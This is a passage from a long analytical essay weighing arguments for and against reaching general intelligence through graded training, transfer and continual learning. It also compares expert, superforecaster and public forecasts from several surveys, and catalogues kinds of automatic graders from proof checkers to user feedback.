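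This weakens Punto Informatico's explanation, since the obvious fact often is in the model. The narrower complaint that a model can contain a fact and fail to use it still stands. Wu and colleagues found that a short instruction closes much of the gap, but such fixes can be fragile. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a structured prompt got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the right answer in all 100 trials. The same instructions worked in 0% and 30% of trials when they were placed inside two longer prompts of the kind a commercial product uses.

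The example counts mainly against the transfer route. If models fully carried over the habit of checking their work from mathematics, they should notice that the car is missing. The grading route remains open, because these questions have right answers and developers could train on thousands of them. The 2026 results weaken the original example, since the best models now pass it, but they support the narrower complaint.

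### Answer keys, exams and sales pitches

Most decisions at work can't be checked against a correct answer. A manager who drops a product never finds out how it would have sold, and a teacher can't rerun the year to see whether a pupil needed more pressure or less. No program can mark such decisions right or wrong, so models can't be trained directly on a lot of valuable work through automatic grading, unless model judges turn out to be good enough. This objection doesn't rule out transfer from graded tasks to that work, because people also develop judgement in one setting and use it in another.

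Patel makes a version of this point in his interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). Junior researchers pick up a way of thinking when they and a senior colleague talk and look at each other's code, rather than by working through a series of automatically graded tasks. This shows that judgement can be learned without an answer key, as optimists would hope, but it also suggests that people learn it in a way that current training doesn't reproduce. Optimists reply that judging work is often easier than doing it, so a model could act as the grader. The objection still stands wherever people can't agree on what good work looks like, because they couldn't tell whether such a grader was any good.

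A related complaint is that being good at tests isn't the same as being intelligent. Most people have known someone who did very well in exams and badly at the job. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks says that demonstrations don't measure whether a model can keep to the point of a question when statistical patterns lead away from it. This objection doesn't rule out any route to general intelligence, but it weakens the evidence for all of them, because most of that evidence is test scores. Optimists can answer it only with results from real work, which are slower to collect.

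The other two lay arguments are about the people making the promises. AI companies need investors, and promising general intelligence can raise more money than promising a better search tool. That is a good reason to discount what their executives say, but it isn't evidence about the training itself. The same discount applies to prominent doubters. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, now runs Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion to try a different technical approach. Sutton has also co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build the kind of learning system he thinks language models lack.

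Distrust of the companies is widespread. Futurism cites an Economist/YouGov poll in which 70% of Americans said AI is moving too fast and about 64% thought the general population was unlikely ever to benefit economically. But these questions are about pace and benefit rather than whether AI will work, and a person could think it is moving too fast because they expect it to work.

The argument from failed promises is more useful because it gives a starting estimate. AI has been through periods of high hopes followed by "winters", when interest and funding fell. If earlier forecasts of machines that could do anything were wrong, a new one deserves a low probability until there is direct evidence. Optimists answer that forecasts of failure have a poor record too. By 2026 there is a great deal of direct evidence in mathematics and code, so the old failures should count for less there, but they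 still justify a low starting estimate in fields without graders.

### Sutskever on weak generalisation

Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that he couldn't easily reconcile how well models did on hard tests with how little they had changed the economy. He described asking a model to fix a bug. It apologised and introduced a second bug, and when he pointed that out, it apologised again and brought back the first.

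Part of his explanation is the choice of training tasks. Text prediction used all the text a company could get, so nobody had to choose what to include. Reinforcement learning needs specific tasks, and he thinks developers, perhaps without meaning to, base them on the tests they want their models to do well on at release. Patel suggested that, if so, the researchers are the ones doing the reward hacking.

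This would matter less if the resulting skills transferred well to other tasks, but Sutskever thinks they don't. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever says models are a more extreme version of the first, because developers collect every past problem and generate more.

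Patel objected that text prediction alone might give a model its 10,000 hours of practice in every subject at once. Sutskever agreed that the quantity of text is its great strength. But he pointed out that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of that data and knows much less, yet doesn't make some of the mistakes models make. Evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so easily, but it can't easily explain how they learn mathematics or programming, which are too recent. He concludes that people have a better way of learning in general.

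If Sutskever is right, the transfer route fails and the small-dataset route becomes expensive, because each dataset covers less. The grading route remains open, since a company can afford to give a model 10,000 hours of practice in every field that has a grader. That would be a clumsy way to reach skilled-human level across most intellectual work, but it would still meet the working definition. The AI-research route also remains partly open, because Sutskever takes human learning as proof that a better method exists, and automated researchers might find it.

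He is also less sceptical than people who quote him may think. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", but he also expected a system that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, in 5 to 20 years. He thought the companies using current methods could earn enormous revenues in the meantime. Progress in mathematics and code showed no sign of petering out in 2026, though his argument implies that it would peter out last in these fields.

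### Sutton and LeCun on learning from the world

Sutton's criticism starts earlier, with text prediction. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he says that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, while an intelligent system has to learn what will happen if it acts. He argues that without a goal, no action is better than another, and the model has nothing to check its knowledge against.

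Patel replied that graded training supplies a goal. He argued that a model that reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad is surely trying to get the problems right, and asked why this could not be extended to other fields. Sutton accepted that such a model has a goal of a kind, but said mathematics is different. He argued that the consequences of a step in a proof follow from rules the system already has, whereas an agent can learn the consequences of an action in the world only by observing them.

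Sutton also thinks imitation is the wrong place to start. He sees no reason in principle why a system couldn't begin with human knowledge and then learn from experience, but says that in practice researchers get attached to the human knowledge, and methods that scale better overtake them. Patel answers that imitation gives a model reasonable first attempts, some of which must succeed before graded training can work. DeepSeek's experience with its base model supports Patel. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human text to fossil fuels, which are not renewable but were not a dead end for civilisation. He expects language models to reach general intelligence first, and then to build successors closer to what Sutton has in mind.

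Sutton's view had changed little by 2026. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls the use of synthetic training data "a big mistake". He and Javed, his Oak Lab co-founder, start from what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent will always have more to learn. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. To train it on artificial data, a company would first need experts who know what the right data looks like.

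Sequoia's interviewer pointed out that some newer self-driving companies have trained largely in simulation and got good results. Javed asked how many engineers it took to build the simulator and correct it whenever it differed from real driving. This is a strong objection to the grading route because it implies that the supply of graders depends on skilled labour. It doesn't show that the route is impossible, and it would be much weaker if AI systems could build and correct the simulators themselves. It is also a weaker objection to the argument from transfer, because transfer is supposed to reduce the number of simulators needed.

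Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, still considers language models no viable path to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. He wants systems that learn from sources richer than text and build a "world model" that predicts how a situation will change. Sutskever credits him with observing that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. The usual reply is that language and video models already predict many simple physical outcomes, so they must have picked up some such model. LeCun's objection is most serious for robots and for any definition of general intelligence that includes them. If the definition covers only intellectual work, the objection matters only as far as that work depends on understanding the physical world, as in engineering or surgery planning.

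### Models that stop learning

Specialists most often point to the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skill while working. Karpathy listed it among the missing abilities in an October 2025 interview, where he said the problems with AI agents would take about a decade to work through. A model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed after release, so the model doesn't gain lasting skill from a year of work the way a new employee can.

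The simplest reply is that a model can keep notes. In *Andrej Karpathy*, ctoth's Hacker News thread on the interview, one reader describes giving an agent a file of lessons that it updates after each session and reads before the next. Another answers that the notes will soon outgrow the amount of text a model can take in at once. Notes also work better for facts than for skills, which is why it is hard to learn tennis from a book.

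Some companies do update a model's weights from use. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, collects data from many users and retrains its code-completion model on it. Javed accepts this as continual learning but calls it inefficient, because it doesn't let someone teach their own copy something specific. Training a model on one person's examples as they arrive tends to damage what it has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton says it is "totally curable". His remedy gives every weight its own learning rate, so that most barely move, and keeps adding new random units to the network to test whether they help. He and Javed hope to build a much better version over the next couple of years, which they say would require training a new model from scratch.

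This objection applies to all four routes. Training on graded tasks happens before release, when nobody knows the customers, colleagues and half-finished plans the model will have to deal with. Transfer can supply good general habits but not those particulars, and a small dataset for each profession won't cover each workplace. On the AI-research route, an automated researcher needs to remember why last month's approach failed. But automated researchers could also work on continual learning itself, so that route could still overcome the objection.

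How much the objection matters depends on how much work needs this kind of learning. Suppose Alice is halfway through a project and her employer replaces her with Bob, a capable stranger. If Bob can read her notes and carry on within the hour, a model with fixed weights could probably do the job too, but if he would need three months to understand the project, the model probably couldn't. Much contract programming may be of the first kind and much management of the second, but the proportion is unknown. Better notes and occasional retraining have weakened the objection for the first kind of work but not for the second.

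### Reliability and long tasks

One of the main objections from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, is that a system that is usually right but fails unpredictably can't be trusted with important work. He still had doubts in September 2026, when the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported that he disputed claims that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was general intelligence.

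Karpathy draws on his years working on self-driving cars at Tesla. In a passage that the Hacker News readers discuss, he calls progress a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before. He says the team got through two or three nines in his roughly five years at Tesla. If a job needs five nines, that demonstration is about a fifth of the way there.

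Small differences in reliability at each step make a large difference over a long task. If a job has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 0.5% of jobs. At 99% it finishes about 61%, and at 99.9% about 95%. Progress can therefore look sudden from outside, since going from 90% to 99% takes the system from failing almost every job to finishing most of them. The calculation assumes that the system never catches its own errors, so it exaggerates the problem for a model that checks its work.

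Unreliability delays the four routes but doesn't block any. Graded training is good at making correct answers more frequent, so reliability should improve fastest where graders exist. The coding agents that so impressed Karpathy by April 2026 fit this pattern. The objection is therefore weaker now for programming, but it remains serious for tasks where nobody notices a mistake until much later.

Thane Ruthenis's essay *A Bear Case: My Predictions Regarding AI Progress* (2025) combines several of these doubts into a forecast. Ruthenis expects reinforcement learning to produce tools that are reliable for particular tasks and settings but fail elsewhere. He also expects a one-off improvement in fields where answers are hard to check, from having models grade models or letting them reason for longer. He had expected reasoning models to learn a compact method that works for problems of any length.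 He thinks they have instead learned to reason over a fixed distance, and that each extension takes steeply more computing power.

If that's correct, the transfer route stops early, and the grading route requires paying for each new field and each longer task. The AI-research route would stall as well, because research requires keeping track of a picture that gets more complicated as the work goes on. Ruthenis expected more training to let models handle only slightly longer tasks, and the progress of coding agents since then counts against that part of the forecast. That progress is much weaker evidence about work outside the graded fields.

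Optimists reply that training on many varied tasks should teach a general skill of staying on course, as practice at many kinds of project does for people. They therefore expect each new kind of task to need less training than the last as the variety of training tasks grows. On Ruthenis's view, a new field should take about as much training as earlier ones did, and the amount needed should rise steeply with the length of the task.

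## Who holds which view, and why the audiences differ

Surveys only partly support Toner's picture of hopeful machine-learning researchers and sceptical outsiders. In the largest comparison, the public usually expects slower progress than experts do. But AI researchers disagree about whether current methods will lead to general intelligence, and most respondents to the best-known survey on the question thought those methods would not.

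### What AI researchers say about scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published that survey in March 2025 alongside chapters by a panel of 24 experienced researchers (AAAI, 2025). Of those who answered the question, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield general intelligence. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presented the survey as doubt about language models, but the question covered every current approach.

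The survey had 475 respondents. Of these, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on, so the 76% is a share of a smaller group. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If the share for general intelligence fell in that range, about 150 to 260 people answered those questions, and they were probably the people with the firmest opinions.

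The project ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, so people answered at most a couple of months after DeepSeek published R1, and some may have answered before. Many of them could have taken "current AI approaches" to mean ever larger models trained to predict text. In the same survey, 62% thought that symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. That is a doubt about neural networks in general, and we can infer little from it about how these researchers would view automatic graders or transfer today.

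A more recent poll found less doubt about current methods. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people between 1 and 9 October 2026, all of whom had published or contributed to AI papers. Of these, 52.4% said general intelligence needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods are enough, and 26.2% said they might be. The drop from 76% to 52% could reflect eighteen months of progress, but the question and the sample also changed, and the newer sample was small.

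The Cybernews poll had 103 respondents. On a separate question about when general intelligence would arrive, 22.3% said it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. Those groups total 68 people, and 54 people said a breakthrough was necessary, so at least 19 must have given both answers. Short timelines therefore don't imply faith in current methods. Some researchers expect general intelligence soon because they expect somebody to make that breakthrough.

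Researchers' views also seem to depend on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at frontier companies, although all of them accepted that AI could in principle improve itself recursively. A survey of mostly academics, like AAAI's, will probably show more doubt than one taken inside the companies.

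Toner's claim that "many" people in machine learning hold the hopeful view can still be true, because a quarter of a large field is many people. But these findings contradict the stronger claim that experts as a group hold that view and lay people as a group doubt it.

### Two dates from the same researchers

The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers since 2016 when machines will match people. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Researchers at the frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

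The survey's main question is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The year by which respondents gave this a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. Over eight years, the wait until that date fell from 45 years to 18.

These dates come from averaged curves. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts asked half the participants how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. It fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50%. It told participants to think about feasibility and ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines.

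AI Impacts also asked researchers when machines could fully automate every occupation. The 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the one for tasks. This is odd, because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts can't fully explain the difference, though definitions and wording probably contribute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys.

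Expert forecasts can be used to argue that human-level AI is coming soon or that it is far off, because the date is 2042 or 2098 depending on which question is quoted. Both questions are about AI that can do every task or every job, which is a higher bar than skilled-human performance across most intellectual work. The same researchers might well give an earlier date for that.

### Three audiences on the same questions

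The Forecasting Research Institute compares experts with the public by asking both the same questions in a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The experts are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of them qualified by finishing a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

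The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026. Two of the survey's questions used a measure from METR, which times human experts on software tasks and then finds the longest tasks that a model completes with a given success rate.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
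| Year by which a model is as likely as not to manage 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest task at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, asked in summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| The same question, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

The first two rows are medians and the last two are means. The groups differ widely on 8-hour tasks but only slightly on the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so the public's forecast of 3 hours implied one doubling in a little over eight months. At that pace, the record would pass 8 hours around the end of 2027, about ten years before the public's median date. The experts' answers also imply a slowdown, since the pace they forecast through 2026 would reach 8 hours in autumn 2027, but their median date is 2030.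 The superforecasters' answers imply hardly any slowdown. Medians from separate questions needn't describe any one person, but the public seems to accept the recent pace and to expect it to end soon.

These are also software tasks, which are among the easiest to grade automatically, so lay people's doubts don't come only from the belief that nobody can grade an essay or a business decision.

The impact scale is Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10. The average expert gives AI a 70% chance of reaching at least level 8 by 2040. A technology can reach level 8 without general intelligence, as electricity did, so a high score is only loosely related to the dispute about graded training.

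To count as general intelligence in the panel's question, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert sees an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median forecast for the year is 2050. This implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates the forecast. Superforecasters also give an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

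Experts also differ widely from one another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey that asked experts for the chance that, by 2040, AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%. Such a wide gap among experts makes the average difference between experts and the public look less important.

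### Problems with the panel, and evidence that points the other way

Critics have faulted some of the panel's questions. One question in the first survey offered only three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress. Even the slow scenario had AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Someone who expected less than that could only choose "slow", and reading the list may have made rapid progress seem more normal. One of the report's authors replied that the question asked for the best match, so "slow" could also cover slower progress, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

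Respondents also had to predict what share of the panel would pick each scenario in 2030, and the Institute at first incorrectly reported their answers as probabilities. Someone who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" gives the same answer as someone for whom 30% is only a best guess. The Institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out. The question on general intelligence has a milder version of the problem, because respondents predict the year in which most panellists will agree that such a system exists, and people might recognise one late or argue about it for years.

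The definition in that question also varies slightly. A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute post describes a system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile. It's unclear how much this difference affects a median forecast of 2050, but it would matter to anyone who thinks AI will soon meet the lower standard.

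The public sample has a different weakness. People who keep answering long forecasting surveys about AI are unusually engaged, and they probably know more about it than most adults do. If knowing more about AI makes people expect more progress, the true gap between experts and the public is wider than the one measured in the panel.

Portfolio reports that the public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts across the panel's questions. For example, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%.

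There are exceptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 survey of the panel in which the public gave a slightly earlier date than experts did for when three companies with at most five employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median was the end of 2031 for the public, 2032 for experts and 2033 for superforecasters.

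Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and colleagues gave three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 to 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. According to Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the AI experts and the public both leaned more towards rapid progress, while the superforecasters leaned towards slow progress. The differences were small, and a scenario question may have the faults described above. Still, the result doesn't fit a simple split between sceptical lay people and convinced experts. Perhaps people find a vivid description of advanced AI easy to believe, but become more cautious when they have to name a year or a percentage.

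None of the questions described so far mentions automatic grading. The Cybernews question comes closest to covering transfer, because its definition of general intelligence requires a system to match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including activities that differ from its original training. So the 22.3% who said such a system exists were, on a literal reading, claiming a good deal of transfer. But Cybernews did not ask them whether the skill came from training on mathematics and code or from separate training in each field, and Toner's two questions depend on that distinction.

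### Polls about hope and worry

The gap between experts and the public is much wider in the many better-known polls that ask whether AI will be good for people. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap between AI insiders* reports that 69% of experts but only 21% of the public thought AI would benefit the economy. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%.

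Like the YouGov questions about pace and benefit, these questions don't measure what people believe about AI's capabilities. The same article reports that 64% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, and most of them presumably think it will be able to do the work.

The two kinds of opinion can also change independently. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, and anxiety also rose. Neither trend shows whether more people now expect AI to match human ability.

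### Do lay people doubt because they haven't seen the evidence?

Toner thinks this is often part of the reason. The superforecasters offer an indirect test, because they qualify by forecasting geopolitical events accurately and need no background in AI. If knowledge of the evidence explains the difference in views, people who are good at looking things up should hold views closer to the experts' than to the general public's.

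In summer 2025 the superforecasters were about midway between the experts and the public, but nine months later, in spring 2026, they were much nearer the experts. Their mean impact score rose by 0.39 points between the two surveys, compared with 0.20 for the experts and only 0.07 for the public. On 8-hour software tasks they had become more optimistic than the experts. This fits Toner's explanation fairly well, although the experts' published forecasts may also have influenced the superforecasters, and Karger's results point the other way.

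Lack of familiarity can't explain AI researchers' doubts, however, because respondents to the AAAI survey know how the training works. Some of them also think the public overestimates AI. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter of the AAAI report led by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, argues that generative AI is perhaps most people's introduction to the field, and that they lack the tools to judge claims about it. Among respondents who chose this theme, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality, which the chapter takes to mean that the public expects too much.

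Only 36% of the survey's respondents (about 170 people) answered that theme, and the chapter warns that they were self-selected. The question also didn't ask which way the perception was wrong. But the chapter's argument is reasonable and compatible with Toner's. One person believes an advertisement that AI can do anything, while another sees a chatbot tell a man to walk to the car wash and concludes that it can do nothing. Neither has good evidence, and more of it would lower the first person's estimate of AI's abilities and raise the second's.

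### Do the two groups use different products?

The audiences may also disagree because they are describing different systems. In April 2026, Karpathy contrasted users of free voice assistants with users of paid coding agents, and both groups could be describing their own systems accurately.

This explanation is plausible because developers have concentrated graded training on code, so the people who see the biggest gains are mostly programmers. If it is right, programmers who use the best agents should expect more progress than equally educated people who don't use them. The most direct test would be to compare people's expectations by what they use or pay for, but none of the surveys here reports its results that way.

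The panel's results only partly fit this explanation. The public's forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours, close to the experts' 3.4, whereas people who had seen only weak products might be expected to underestimate what systems will do by then. The question may have included the current record, which would correct for a bad impression from their own use. If so, the public still had doubts about the following decade even when they knew how good the best systems are.

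Access to products doesn't easily explain the split among researchers either, since academics can subscribe to the same coding agents as anyone else. But researchers at the frontier companies also work with models months before release, and with far more computing power. This could explain some of the difference between their views and the academics' when Field and colleagues interviewed them in 2025.

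### Do experts believe because it pays?

Researchers at frontier AI companies often hold shares whose value depends on AI doing well. People who expect little from AI are also less likely to join these companies. Both facts should make the researchers' forecasts more optimistic than the evidence alone would. Consistent with this, Portfolio notes that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much less progress than the leaders of the AI companies do.

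Klement also suspects the AI experts in Karger's study of self-interest. They expected more economic growth from AI than the other groups did, which Klement calls partly "talking your own book". That may be right, but the people with the most to gain from AI also see the newest systems first, so we can't tell from a survey whether money or information made them more hopeful.

Superforecasters have no obvious stake in AI companies, yet in spring 2026 they expected AI to complete 8-hour software tasks two years sooner than the experts did. Financial interest can't explain that difference. It better explains the most extreme forecasts, which come from company leaders and investors, than the ordinary difference between an AI expert and a member of the public.

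Like Sutskever and Sutton, some other doubters have something to gain. In the AAAI survey, 74% of those who answered the perception theme said hype drives the direction of AI research, and another 12% said theoretical research suffers as a result. Some of these respondents may work on methods that lose money and students to language models. They could be right about scaling, but they have as much of a stake in the answer as a researcher who owns shares in OpenAI.

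Self-selection also affects who answers the surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may attract people optimistic about the field, while AI Impacts probably reaches too few people at the frontier companies, who tend to be the most optimistic. Nine out of ten invited researchers did not reply, so nobody knows which effect is larger.

### Do they mean different things by intelligence?

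Definitions have the largest measured effect. AI Impacts' two dates are 56 years apart, while experts and the public differ by only seven years on software tasks.

The same thing happens with the shortest timelines. More than a fifth of Cybernews's respondents said general intelligence already exists, defined as performing a wide range of tasks at the level of a well-trained person. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050, under a definition that covers every non-physical occupation and includes a limit on cost. The surveys were five months apart and used different samples, but much of the gap between "already" and 2050 must come from the definitions. A system that writes excellent software and decent legal memos could count as general under the first definition but fail the second because it is a poor secondary-school teacher.

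Lay people may differ from experts in what they count as intelligence, as suggested by the complaint that exams don't measure it. Surveys that define the term in advance hide this difference. If the term is left undefined, researchers can't tell whether respondents disagree about its meaning or about the facts.

Experts and the public disagree about the pace of progress as well as about definitions. The question about 8-hour software tasks used the same standard for everyone and didn't mention intelligence, yet the public's median was seven years later than the experts'.

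### Whose forecasts have held up

If one group had a clearly better forecasting record, readers could give its view more weight. So far, most of the forecasts that have come due concern benchmarks, and most errors have been underestimates of progress.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached the 33% predicted for 2030.

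The error of 19 percentage points is smaller than it sounds, because it amounts to about three problems. A reader commented under the Institute's post that this section had only 15. The four best models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, which added two to the combined total.

Earlier forecasts show the same pattern. In a September 2025 paper, the Institute found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts).

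The public did no better on the one comparable question with an early answer. On 8 May 2026, while the spring survey was still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80% success. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was close to the other groups' medians of 3.4 and 3.5 hours. One result isn't enough to rank three groups with such similar forecasts, but it is evidence against the public's forecast, which was the lowest.

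More optimistic forecasters have done better on benchmarks. The AI Futures Project, some of whose members wrote *AI 2027*, ran an open forecasting survey for 2025. The median participant expected AI to beat people at every cognitive task by 2030. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the participants' combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much attention the public would pay to AI.

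Benchmarks consist almost entirely of gradable tasks, so this evidence supports the optimists most in the fields where their case is already strongest. The revenue result is more interesting because it comes from outside the benchmarks, but customers might be paying mainly for help with code, which is also gradable.

Forecasts of general intelligence itself are much harder to score. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, examines the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. Benaich judged two of the previous edition's ten predictions correct, five partly correct and three wrong. He counts a prediction as fully correct only if every condition in it came true. The last of his nine new predictions is "AGI 2027", which he does not define. By Cybernews's definition, more than a fifth of the researchers it polled would have said the prediction had come true before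 2027 began, while by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, the median expert would call it about 23 years too early.

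## How much work can be graded automatically?

Forecasts about benchmarks resolve quickly because a computer can grade the answers. Producing general intelligence by training on automatically graded tasks requires developers to grade most paid intellectual work in a similar way, quickly and millions of times. Several kinds of automatic grader exist, but the ones that cover the most work are the least reliable.

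### From proof checkers to user feedback

The table runs from the strictest kind to the loosest.

| Grader | How it marks an attempt | Work it can grade | Work it can't grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | Checks every step of a proof written in a formal language | Theorems, and software with a formal specification | Whether a theorem is worth proving |
| Unit tests | Run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results | Bug fixes, new functions, speed | Whether a colleague could maintain the code |
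| Matching a reference answer | Compares the final answer with a stored one by a fixed rule | Calculations, multiple-choice exams | Explanations, or right answers in unexpected words |
| Simulated computer environment | Lets the model act in a copy of a website or office system, then inspects the result | Booking a flight, updating a customer database | Negotiating with a real supplier |
| Model judge with a reference answer | Asks a language model whether two answers mean the same | Short written answers in medicine or law exams | Questions whose answer nobody knows yet |
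| Rubric | Asks a model judge to check a list of criteria | Medical advice, research summaries | Qualities that nobody thought to list |
| Reward model | Predicts which answer people would prefer | Tone, everyday requests | Whether a persuasive answer is true |
| User feedback | Records whether the user accepted the result | Code completion, editing, shopping | Mistakes the user can't see |

Many mathematicians write formal proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules and earlier results. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry", so an accepted proof with no "sorry" is complete. The checker doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant.

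Unit tests are weaker than proofs, because code can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried. But a reader of Toner's essay points out that a program can earn partial credit for passing 7 of 10 tests, while a proof earns nothing until it is finished.

Simulated environments extend this idea to office work. A developer copies an airline's booking site, gives the model a request, then runs a script to check whether the right booking is in the database. The developer can reset the copy and run thousands at once. Someone still has to write the request and the script for each task, and finding the right booking in the database doesn't show whether the traveller would have preferred a later flight.

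A reward model starts from people's choices between pairs of answers. Training usually fits a score *r* so that

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

If A scores one point higher, the model predicts that about 73% of people will choose it. The score measures what people like, so it is reasonable for grading a birthday message but risky for grading a diagnosis.

Feedback from users is easy to collect once a product is popular. Toner suggests letting people mark each task an agent attempts with a tick or a cross, and training the next agent on the results. In April 2025 she thought agents weren't yet useful enough for people to supply many ticks. Coding tools have since become useful enough, and programmers can often see at once whether a suggestion works, but a client who asks whether a contract is safe may not learn for years whether the answer was right.

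### Using answer keys in other subjects

Fixed rules can't grade every problem, even in school mathematics. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their exam data had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. Across a mix of subjects, the share was 45.4%. To train on the rest, they used a model as the judge instead of a rule.

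The researchers took 638,000 university exam questions in at least 48 subjects, including medicine, chemistry, economics and education, and removed the multiple-choice options so that the model had to write its own answer. A judge model was given the question, the last line of the model's working and the expert's answer, and decided whether the answers matched. When two large models acted as judges, their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was above 0.86 in mathematics and 0.88 in the mixed subjects. The researchers then trained a much smaller judge on 160,000 verdicts from one of these models, so that grading would take less computation.

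The model scored 15.0% on the mixed-subject test before training. After training on 30,000 questions, its best run reached 26.3% with rule-based grading and 31.2% with the small judge. The gap grew with more data. Between 20,000 and 100,000 questions, the score fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with rule-based grading and rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the judge. In the judge-graded run on 100,000 questions, the model scored 39.3% in the humanities and 35.1% in science and engineering.

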